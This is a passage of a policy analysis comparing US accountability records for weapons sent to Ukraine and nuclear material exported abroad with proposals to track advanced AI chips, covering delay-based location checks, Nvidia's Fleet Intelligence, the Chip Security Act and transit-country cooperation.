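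Some reports still arrived late. The DoD inspector general reviewed five Ukrainian reports on the loss or destruction of 44 night-vision devices. They had arrived an average of 246 days after the losses, although the agreement then in force allowed only four days after Ukrainian personnel learned of a loss. According to a passage quoted by Nordot, a separate DoD OIG report, *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024), warned that late and incomplete loss reports made it harder to recognise possible violations.

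Record-keeping improved in Ukraine but got worse in Israel, even though Israel is a close ally with a capable military. According to Defense News (2025), the US Defense Department had records for 69 per cent of monitored items in Israel before the war in Gaza, but only 44 per cent in November 2024. Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions there. These figures measure something slightly different from the overdue share in Ukraine.

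Even accurate records are useful only if someone acts on them. The Intercept (2025) reported that GAO found Defense Department staff abroad relied on "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to refer to the State Department. Two officers could therefore disagree about whether to report the same missing launcher.

### Approved transfers that the Pentagon missed

The closest parallel to a chip re-export is a third-party transfer, in which one foreign government gives American weapons to another. Between February 2022 and June 2023, the State Department approved such transfers to Ukraine from 14 countries, but it did not always tell the Defense Department, which kept the database. The donor countries also did not always say when they had delivered the weapons.

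As a result, a missile could be in Ukraine while the database still listed it in the donor country. The inspector general's sample of 174 weapons included 32 from third-party transfers. American staff had inventoried none of the 32 on their way into Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had inventoried nine, and the help desk had added seven of those to Ukraine's list only after the Ukrainians scanned them. The inspector general concluded that without those scans, the database would most likely still have shown the weapons in the donor countries.

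This is the same error as a registry entry that still shows the Gigabyte rack in Malaysia after someone has taken it to Shanghai. But in Ukraine's case the donor, the recipient and the United States all wanted the transfer, and neither the donor nor the recipient had anything to gain by hiding it. The record was wrong because two American departments had not agreed which of them would inform the other.

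Tracking of weapons from third-party transfers also improved least. In the follow-up, the inspector general found no inventory data for 30 per cent of these weapons. The two departments still had no agreement on notifying the American offices in the donor and receiving countries. The Defense Department accepted a recommendation to help write one.

BIS could avoid this failure with chips by updating the registry whenever it grants a re-export licence, then asking the new owner to confirm delivery. That would not help with re-exports for which nobody applies for a licence.

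### Where American uranium goes

American companies and agencies have exported nuclear material for civilian use since the 1950s under *nuclear cooperation agreements*. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) reported that 27 were in force. US law requires a partner to promise, among other things, that it will use the material peacefully, protect it from theft, and not send it to another country or an unauthorised person without American consent. The partner confirms these promises in writing before each transfer. If a partner without nuclear weapons later tests a nuclear device, its agreement lets the United States demand the material back, though the United States had never done so as of 2011.

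The official record is the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a database that the Energy Department and the NRC run. American facilities report their exports and imports, and when partners report transfers between foreign countries, the Energy Department adds some of them.

Suppose an American company shipped 10 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a material that can fuel a research reactor or a bomb, to a foreign laboratory in 1975. The database would show the shipment. If the laboratory then used some of the uranium in its reactor, stored the spent fuel and sent the unused part to another site in the same country, the database would show none of that unless the partner reported it and American officials entered it. The people who run the database told GAO that it was an accurate record of exports but nobody should use it to estimate what was still abroad.

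Two governments can correct such a record through an *annual reconciliation*, in which they compare their books and settle the differences. In 2011, the United States did this with five partners, only one of which exchanged figures for each facility. According to an Energy Department presentation, Japan's report was 69 pages long, while a single page covered EURATOM, the European nuclear body that then had 27 member states. Moving material from a laboratory in one EURATOM country to a laboratory in another would not have changed the total on that page.

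In 1992, Congress ordered the NRC to find out where all the exported highly enriched uranium was. The NRC estimated that 17,500 kilograms remained abroad but could verify the location of only 1,160 kilograms, or less than 7 per cent. Its estimates matched the foreign partner's figures in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight more the partner did not answer in time. More than half of the cases matched even though so little of the uranium was verified, so a few large holders probably had most of the rest.

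The NRC had only 90 days, and said a thorough comparison could take several more months if EURATOM agreed to take part. These limits could reasonably excuse an incomplete comparison in 1993, but GAO found no sign that anyone had completed it in the following 18 years.

### The questions nobody asked

Foreign refusal was only part of the problem, because the Energy Department and the NRC had not systematically asked partners for their inventories. All but four of the 27 agreements required the partner to report its inventory if the United States asked, or to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report it. No American law or policy required the agencies to ask, and officials said that regular tracking by facility would mean negotiating new terms.

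None of the agreements gave American officials a right to inspect how a partner protected the nuclear material, so they could visit only with the partner's permission. They made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Sites met international security guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. For the other seven, the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. The site supervisor at one research reactor rejected the team's assessment, saying that security was a matter of national sovereignty. Other countries took the teams' advice and built new fences.

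The Energy Department, the NRC and the State Department disagreed with most of GAO's recommendations. They called annual reconciliations with every partner impractical and unwarranted. They also said IAEA inspections already helped account for the material, and that demanding access could damage sensitive relationships.

IAEA inspectors check whether countries without nuclear weapons are diverting material from peaceful use, which is the main danger. But they don't record which material came from the United States, and the IAEA normally keeps each country's figures confidential, so the United States can't use the inspections to tell whether a partner has moved American uranium without its consent. AI chips have no equivalent of the IAEA, so BIS could not answer critics of its own records by pointing to such inspections.

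The agencies also feared that partners would demand the same information in return, and GAO accepted that this concern deserved care. If the United States and Australia accounted for material facility by facility, Australia would have to report on a few sites, while the United States would have to report on hundreds that held Australian material. GAO gave less weight to the claim that a fuller record would cost too much, because the agencies had not worked out the cost. Australia, which then exported about 13 per cent of the world's uranium, reconciled its records with every partner each year.

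Later reviews found some of the same gaps. The agencies had still not completed the inventory of American plutonium abroad that GAO had recommended in 2011. GAO found that 11 foreign sites with over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium had not had a security visit from officials in more than 20 years (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*). The Energy Department blamed political and technical difficulties, including getting access to important sites.

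### What is different about chips

In some ways, chips are easier to record than weapons or uranium. Normal use doesn't destroy a chip, as it does a missile. Ukraine reported only totals for many of the missiles it had fired, so the database still listed thousands of them as active and then as overdue. A chip also remains a distinct item, whereas uranium can change form inside a reactor. Most large data centres are far from any battlefield, and an inspector can return to the same building the next year.

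Private ownership of the chips is the harder problem. For Ukraine's 40,000 or so weapons, American officials dealt with one government, which badly wanted more of them and had agreed to account for those it had. Megaspeed, one private company among many, imported at least 136,000 GPUs. American officials know which government to complain to if a NATO country gives away its Stingers without permission, but when a company resells its servers that way, its government has usually made no promise they could invoke.

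Private owners can also sell chips for profit much more easily than a laboratory can sell uranium, because there is a large open market for servers and a buyer in Shenzhen can use one immediately. The arms and nuclear records went wrong even though most holders had no such temptation, so a chip registry with the same rules and staffing would probably have larger gaps and more falsified entries.

### An overdue inventory is not a lost weapon

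The $1.005 billion in the Ukraine report is the value of weapons that had not been inventoried on time, including some that had already been used against Russian tanks. The inspector general did not examine whether any weapons had been diverted. A senior Defense Department official objected that the government could reasonably conclude Ukraine was meeting its obligations, and that a complete, real-time inventory was not practicable in a war. The official may have been right about both, but many of the items that had not been inventoried should still have existed. In a sample of 129 reusable Stinger and Javelin firing units that had entered the database before October 2022, 121 had not been inventoried.

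An incomplete record can still help investigators find stolen weapons, and it helps more as the number of overdue inventories falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country holds 10,000 monitored weapons and thieves have taken 100 of them. Nobody can inventory a stolen weapon, so all 100 are overdue. If 60 per cent of inventories are overdue, an investigator who checks 120 of the 6,000 overdue weapons at random will find about two thefts. If only 12 per cent are overdue, checking 120 of the 1,200 will find about ten. This works only if nobody is reporting stolen weapons as present, so Americans would still need to inspect some of the weapons that Ukrainian forces have scanned.

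A serial number is also useful long after an inventory was due. If police in another country seize a Javelin firing unit, the database can show which government last had it, even if the entry is two years old, and this gives investigators a place to start. A chip registry could do the same for a server seized in Hong Kong if it had recorded at least the server's first sale.

Records may deter theft and illegal sales, but the effect is hard to measure. A soldier takes a bigger risk selling a launcher that someone will check by serial number in three months than selling an unlisted rifle. In the nuclear case, Energy Department officials told GAO that nobody had stolen American material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two rods of low-enriched fuel disappeared. GAO replied that reported thefts were a poor measure when the inventory was incomplete, and a theft from a site with poor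 records may indeed go unreported. But large thefts of bomb-grade uranium would be hard to keep secret for decades, so the lack of any known case is mildly reassuring. There is no such reassurance for AI chips, since at least one plea deal already concerns H100s that reached China.

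## Can location checks and supplier records replace foreign cooperation?

An AI chip can respond to a message sent over the internet, and its response time limits how far it can be from the sender. American officials could use this to check on chips in Malaysia without sending anyone there. They could also search the records that Nvidia and the server makers already keep. Both methods require less from foreign governments than inspections do, but they still depend on data centre operators abroad letting the message through and on buyers telling their suppliers the truth.

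### How a location check works

Most current proposals for *location verification* measure delay rather than use GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls and are too easy to fake.

A delay check uses trusted servers, called landmarks, at known locations. Suppose a registry lists a chip in Kuala Lumpur. A landmark in the city sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends back the result. The landmark uses the matching public key to confirm which chip signed, and records how long the exchange took. The number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

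No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took an average of 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 0.005 × 300,000 = 1,500 km of the sender. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200,000 km a second, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km, but the larger figure is safer because a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre.

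A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away. A genuine reply in 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. The reply could have come from up to 1,500 km away, a range that includes Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta. Landmarks in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

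A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but can't make the reply travel faster than light. Delay alone therefore can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. It only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and an area covering half the globe would look suspicious.

Innocent delays also enlarge the area, because every extra millisecond that a chip spends signing or a signal spends on an indirect cable route adds 150 km to the limit. This matters most near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a reply within about one millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

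CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* estimates that location checks are accurate to about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Either would be precise enough to show that a chip had gone from Malaysia to China, but not that it had moved to another data centre across town.

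### What a reply can't show

A reply identifies the chip and puts an upper limit on how far it could be from the landmark. It doesn't show who owns the chip or who is using it. If the Brazilian cloud company rented its eight H100s to a Chinese customer, the replies would stay the same.

Location checks are also of little use when a chip is allowed in a country but a particular user there is not allowed to have it. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese reseller for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. Reuters found the purchase in procurement records, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. BIS had been willing to license some H200 sales to China since January, so the chips may have entered the country lawfully,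 in which case a location check would have placed them in a permitted country. The reseller knew who had bought them, but it was in China and had no reason to tell BIS.

The method also assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access could still extract it. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware. Their best small-scale tests re-identified every chip, which is promising but can't show how well this approach would work on a million chips.

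The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than ones designed into the hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, because the smugglers would have to fake replies for many thousands of chips. That seems right for a 10,000-chip data centre, but less so for a reseller with two servers.

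### When a chip stops replying

A smuggler who can disconnect the chip doesn't need to fake anything. But a chip can also stop responding because it has broken, its owner has switched it off, or someone has changed a firewall setting.

A chip's failure to report its location still helps inspectors decide where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 chips are abroad, smugglers have taken 200 of them offline, and another 1,000 are silent for innocent reasons. An inspector who picked chips at random from the whole list would find a smuggled one about once in 500 tries, compared with about once in six if they picked only from the silent chips. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument to Reuters, saying that location checks would let BIS separate chips that have very likely not been smuggled from those that need attention.

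The advantage shrinks quickly if many honest owners keep their chips offline. Some data centres are *air-gapped*, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. If 20,000 chips in the example were silent for this or other innocent reasons, only about one silent chip in 100 would be smuggled.

Someone then has to find the chips that did not respond. A person in the United States can phone the data centre, but only someone with permission to enter can look in the racks. Researchers at CSET found location checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Location checks therefore reduce the number of visits a host government must allow, but some are still needed.

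Location checks also require the operator's continuing consent, because the operator must keep the chips connected, run any necessary software and let the landmarks' signals through its network. Unlike an inspection, an ordinary check doesn't require the host government to do anything. But the government could block checks by forbidding data centres to send the necessary data to a foreign company.

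In principle, a chip could shut down if it left its permitted country or failed to check in. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* mentions remote locking as a possible later step. Remote locking would impose a penalty without foreign help, but it would also give an American company or agency power over foreign data centres. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

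### What the Chip Security Act would require

According to CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (limiting what a chip can do outside an approved area).

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips going to or moving within foreign countries. According to the text Rehman quotes, the mechanism would reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Commerce would choose among location checks, periodic audits, and allowing a company headquartered in the United States to certify that it has secure control of the chips.

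That choice determines who abroad has to cooperate. Location checks require the operator's consent. Audits do too, and they also require the host government's consent if American officials carry them out. Certification requires little cooperation from either if an American cloud company runs the data centre, but a Malaysian-owned operator could not use certification.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could give an owner time to set out replicas. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced visits. The requirement may also miss some chips that are already abroad. It applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers, so a server that stays with its present owner in Malaysia might never need a mechanism. Moving the server to Shenzhen would trigger the requirement, but a smuggler would probably not comply.

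As introduced in May 2025, the bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. CAIS Action Fund says companies would otherwise keep the location data to themselves.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion in the annual defence package, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs it in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

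### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia is developing location checks before the law requires them. In late 2025, an Nvidia official described an optional feature that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia described the software as a secure way to verify the location and identity of chips for US export compliance.

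A small program that the operator installs on each server sends data about the chips' health and use to Nvidia's cloud service. The service can also check a chip's identity through *attestation*, in which the chip signs a report about its configuration with a built-in key. Nvidia's servers compare the report with expected values, daily or on demand.

Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to NVIDIA's technical introduction to the software. This excludes Hopper chips, including the H100s in the Earthmade charges and the Hao Global plea deal. The older chips may still be able to support location checks, since Transformer reported that researchers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s. The technical introduction explains inventory, health and identity checks but does not mention measuring delay, so outsiders can't judge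 from it how well the software establishes location.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company also refers to "tens of millions" of GPUs in approved countries. A total of 100,000 would be at most 1 per cent of those, though the larger number may include chips that need no tracking. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers or what happens to an operator that refuses.

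The likely penalty is that Nvidia stops supplying the operator. That should persuade a growing cloud company to comply, but the requirement doesn't apply to distributors or shell companies that never claimed to be neoclouds. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, but these visits also depend on customers wanting to stay on good terms with it.

### Feasibility, privacy and trust

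In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

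Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible. But a demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce. The trade associations want someone to validate the technology at global scale before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund replies that this is a catch-22, because nobody can test a worldwide system without deploying it. Commerce could avoid this problem by starting with one model of chip in the five countries that now need licences.

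Hoefer (2025) also argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking equipment would give hackers a new target, that users could reroute or disable signals, and that most of the cost would fall on honest companies. Some of these objections concern GPS parts and real-time tracking, which a delay check doesn't need. Rerouting a signal through another country would normally lengthen the delay. His point about disabling signals is stronger, because the system would then depend on someone investigating chips that stop responding. He is also right that a GPU's location doesn't show who is using it.

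Supporters of location checks say that a check reveals only a chip's rough location and nothing about the work it is doing. CAIS Action Fund adds that operators already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about a customer's plans. This is a fair answer to privacy concerns about a single check, but a database with the rough location of every advanced chip would be more sensitive, especially if it also covered military sites.

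Foreign customers also have to trust the software. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip could track users or be shut down remotely, according to *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* (Ticong, 2025). Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. It has since published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that customers install, and says the program can only read data, not change a server's settings. A Malaysian operator can check that claim in the code, but can't as easily inspect the chip's firmware or Nvidia's cloud service. It may also be reluctant to send data to a company that promises to support audits by BIS.

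### What suppliers' records can do

Nvidia and the server makers can match a serial number to its first buyer without foreign help if the company holding the record is American, but many server makers are not. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, traced the Shanghai rack to its first customer in two days but would not name that customer publicly.

Suppliers also collect written assurances. Buyers of Nvidia's B300, a high-end Blackwell chip, must agree not to export it to prohibited parties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But dishonest buyers will sign too, and a supplier can't enforce the agreement until it discovers a resale. Assurances are more useful if they require the buyer to keep the chips connected and admit inspectors, because the supplier can notice when a buyer stops doing either.

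Customer checks can fail even when everyone involved is in the United States. CBS News reported on Airvres, a Californian company that Nvidia lists as an "elite" partner. It was called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, but changed its name after the United States blacklisted Inspur-related firms in March 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, Airvres exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed, between April 2024 and February 2026. Some or all of those sales may have been lawful, but Nvidia could have investigated its partner's ownership and customers without help from any foreign government.

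A supplier's list of partners also doesn't reliably show who has its chips. At least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese firms that Nvidia names as partners have won contracts since 2022 to supply Chinese institutions on the Entity List, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026). The procurement records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia says any company may join its partner network and that members don't necessarily receive products from it.

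Suppliers may also find a chip when its owner contacts them for warranty or software support. If a server sold in Malaysia came back for repair from an address in Shenzhen, the supplier could tell from its serial number that it had been moved. This catches careless owners, but others can use an independent repair shop or return the broken part through the company that first bought it.

BIS's January 2026 rule on chips of the H200's class requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chips' performance before a seller can send them to China. Nobody abroad has to agree to the test, because the chips are still in the United States and the seller wants the licence. The test guards against a seller shipping something faster than BIS approved, but it can't show who will use the chips. If the laboratory also recorded serial numbers, investigators could identify a licensed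 chip that later turned up with a forbidden user. For now the requirement has little effect, since Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China.

### The B300s in China Telecom's network

In October 2026, Lava, an Israeli security firm, found signs of restricted chips in China without help from a supplier or a government. Data-centre operators often monitor their GPUs with an Nvidia tool called DCGM Exporter, and some had left its output, which included each chip's exact model and unique identifier, open to anyone on the internet. Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 32 B300s, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China.

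The Information reported that the B300s' internet addresses belonged to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, though Lava's post does not name the company. A carrier provides addresses to many customers, so the addresses don't show that China Telecom owned the chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that the hardware could be in another country with its traffic routed through China, and that the finding did not establish any export violation.

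Nvidia did not deny the finding. It said that recent court cases had shown diversion of "less than one half of one percent" and called this "a drop in the bucket". Court cases cover only diversion that investigators have found and prosecutors have charged, so they can't show that the total is small. Half a per cent could also be a large number of chips. Out of 10 million GPUs, it would be 50,000, about as many as Megaspeed has not publicly accounted for.

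Nvidia or a server maker could probably name the first buyers by matching the 32 identifiers to its sales records, and a delay check could help settle whether the chips were in China. Lava found the chips without anyone's consent, but only because the operators had made a mistake. It has urged operators to close off such access, and anyone hiding smuggled chips has good reason to do so.

### Easier licences for chips that can prove where they are

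Location checks depend on the operator, so BIS could offer operators an incentive to cooperate. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes this in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. An exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule let a company in a partly restricted country receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, Burga would have cut the limit to 200 but kept it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. A smuggler would then have needed 50 shell companies instead of six to obtain 10,000 chips without those features.

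To qualify, a chip would have to either let its exporter and BIS confirm regularly, for example every month, that it was not in a forbidden country, or become much less useful if misused. Its security features would also have to resist tampering or reveal it. Chip companies would have to prove that the features worked, which suits BIS because it has few engineers. Burga would not use the scheme for sales to China or Russia, because a government there could put far more effort into defeating the features.

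BIS has since withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, but it could apply the same idea to the country licences in its November 2026 rule. Some sellers would welcome that. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

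Burga argues that his version carries little risk because it tightens the rules for ordinary chips and leaves the limit for certified ones unchanged, so the country would be no worse off if the features failed. That argument would not apply to a scheme that relaxed the present licence requirements. If BIS approved more exports to Malaysia because the chips could report their location, and smugglers evaded the checks, more chips would reach China than do now.

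BIS could limit that risk by licensing chips in stages. It might license 500 chips for a new Malaysian operator, wait six months, and approve another 500 only if the first 500 were still answering location checks from the right area. An operator that planned to grow would have a reason to keep its chips connected. A shell company could still disappear with the first 500, and BIS would then need Malaysian officials to help find them.

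## What makes a transit country cooperate?

The embargo on Russia provides the best recent evidence. Since 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies have tried to stop Western electronics from reaching Russia through countries that never joined their sanctions. Several of those countries tightened their controls, mainly when their own banks and exporters stood to lose business. Much of the trade then moved to China and Hong Kong, where Western governments had less influence.

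### Keeping Western electronics out of Russia

After finding Western parts in Russian missiles and drones, the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up a shared list of the goods that Russia's arms industry most needed. By 2024, this Common High Priority List covered 50 six-digit customs codes, with integrated circuits in the top group. Almost every country uses the same codes, so a customs officer in Kazakhstan could look for these goods without testing a chip or reading EU law. AI servers would be harder to list this way because they share a code with ordinary computers.

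In December 2023, the EU ordered its exporters to include a ban on re-export to Russia in contracts for the most sensitive goods. The duty took effect on 20 March 2024 and exempted sales to a few partner countries, such as Japan. If a German firm sells listed chips to a distributor in Istanbul, the contract must provide adequate remedies in case the distributor sends them to Russia. The firm must also tell its own authorities if it learns of a breach. Turkey doesn't have to pass a law for this to work, but the distributor's customers haven't signed the contract, so the clause gets weaker with each resale.

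The United States put pressure on foreign banks. An executive order of 22 December 2023 let the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system for handling significant transactions linked to Russia's military industry. A Turkish bank that accepted an electronics trader's payments might earn a few thousand dollars but would risk its entire dollar business. Banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including some for harmless goods.

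The transit countries' governments also acted, without adopting the sanctions. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia in March 2023. Kazakhstan belongs to a customs union with Russia, so their border has no routine customs checks. In April 2023, Kazakhstan introduced an online system to track goods crossing its borders. The Emirates announced no ban like Turkey's, although some Emirati banks closed or restricted Russian customers' accounts.

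The timing suggests that the threat to banks did more than the transit ban. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, just after the American order and a year after the ban. But that figure covers all goods, so it doesn't show how much chip shipments fell.

Direct trade fell much more than indirect trade grew. According to Eurostat, EU exports to Russia dropped from about €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023. Over the same period, EU exports to Kyrgyzstan, which is in a customs union with Russia, rose from under €0.3 billion to about €2.7 billion. Even if the whole increase had been re-exported to Russia, it would have replaced only about 5 per cent of the lost direct trade.

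Russia did much better at replacing the goods it needed for the war. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics found that its imports of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below pre-sanctions levels. By then, sellers were shipping these goods mainly from China and Hong Kong.

This is discouraging for a chip registry. The coalition against Russia was broad, and its members had a common adversary and a common list of restricted goods, but determined buyers still got goods through places that would not cooperate. The United States set its AI chip limits alone. If Malaysia became strict, smugglers could try a neighbour with fewer inspectors, though each move would take time and money.

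Pressure on banks might work for AI chips too, because a shipment of servers can cost tens of millions of dollars. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows a chip has moved in violation of the EAR from taking part in any transaction involving it. That could cover a loan secured on a smuggled rack. A Singaporean bank with a large dollar business would take the risk seriously, but a small bank in Shanghai, like the one that lent against the Gigabyte rack, might not.

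### Preapproved buyers in the Emirates

The Emirates were a route for Russian trade, but they have since gained easier access to American AI chips. A BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 lets the Emirati government and a short list of companies receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) names two Emirati AI companies on the list, G42 and Core42, and eight American ones, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other buyers in the Emirates still need a licence, and the November 2026 rule kept this arrangement.

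The exemption applies only if the final consignee and every end user are on the list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Core42 would need a licence to sell a server to an Abu Dhabi bank. G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies. If they don't, they must apply to BIS to keep their status.

A short list of buyers makes tracking easier. BIS has to deal with ten companies, their subsidiaries and one government, all of which expect to buy more chips, instead of dozens of resellers that might disappear. But the list only specifies who may have the chips. Someone would have to count the chips a year later to confirm that they are still there.

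The Emirates offered much more than help with tracking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the country's support for an American military operation and its promise to match its investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States (*News and Updates*, 2026). Fudan University puts the Emirati commitment at about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, and says the Emirates also agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. BIS also praised the Emirates' export controls and noted that the bureau has an export control officer there.

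Few transit countries could make a similar offer. An investment of $1.4 trillion over ten years is $140 billion a year, roughly 30 per cent of Malaysia's annual economic output. The deal also makes it hard to tell how much the United States will reward good tracking alone. Malaysia introduced an export permit in 2025 and the United States imposed a licence requirement on the country in 2026, so a Malaysian minister could reasonably conclude that military ties and investment count for more than permits.

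### Export controls in trade agreements

The United States used tariffs to seek Malaysia's cooperation. In the preamble to their October 2025 trade agreement, published by The American Presidency Project, the two governments said they wanted closer alignment on economic security. The United States agreed to apply a revised tariff rate to Malaysian goods. According to USTR's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, both countries are committed to cooperating on export controls and investment security and to addressing duty evasion. The United States signed a similar agreement with Cambodia on the same day, and announced frameworks with Thailand and Vietnam that also mentioned export controls.

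"Cooperating on export controls" could mean that officials meet once a year, or that Malaysian customs sends BIS the serial number of every server it seizes. A registry needs something close to the second, which would require a more detailed arrangement between the two agencies.

Tariffs are also a clumsy way to enforce such a promise. If 200 servers disappeared from a Malaysian warehouse, the United States could threaten higher duties on Malaysian furniture and rubber gloves, whose makers have nothing to do with AI chips. The threat might get the Malaysian government's attention, but officials would know that carrying it out over one warehouse would be disproportionate.

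The agreement has also been politically controversial in Malaysia. Azmin Ali, an opposition leader and former trade minister, called its Article 5.1 the "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to block imports from China or Russia whenever the United States did, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister at the time, replied that Malaysia only had to discuss such measures and act "if necessary" under its own laws. Article 5.1 concerns trade restrictions, and the export controls are in Article 5.2, but the argument affects both because a looser reading of Malaysia's obligations makes the agreement easier to defend at home and harder for the United States to rely on.

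### The draft rule that asked governments for promises

In early 2026, BIS drafted a rule that would have made some chip sales depend directly on the buyer's government. Bloomberg reported the draft on 5 March. Fudan University's account of the press reports describes three tiers, based on how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, a buyer wanted.

| Size of purchase | What the draft reportedly required |
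|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Lighter treatment, probably through a licence exception |
| From 1,000 to 200,000 chips | Approval from the US government before the buyer could seek an export licence |
| More than 200,000 chips for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and matching investment in American AI |

The Fudan article also predicts that BIS would have required location checks on small purchases and regular inspections of larger data centres. These requirements are the Chinese university centre's own inferences and may not have been in the leaked reports.

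The draft would have asked for government promises for the largest orders, where they were least useful for stopping smuggling. A data centre with 200,000 GB300s is hard to hide, and its owner has good reason to maintain its relationship with Nvidia. Even if Megaspeed had placed a single order for all 136,000 GPUs it is known to have imported, it would have been in the middle tier, and its host governments would not have had to promise anything.

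BIS never issued the rule. On 13 March, the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates reviews of US regulations, listed the rule as withdrawn from review, with no reason given. A White House official had told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls, and another official called it a very early set of ideas. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion but said its worldwide scope suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies.

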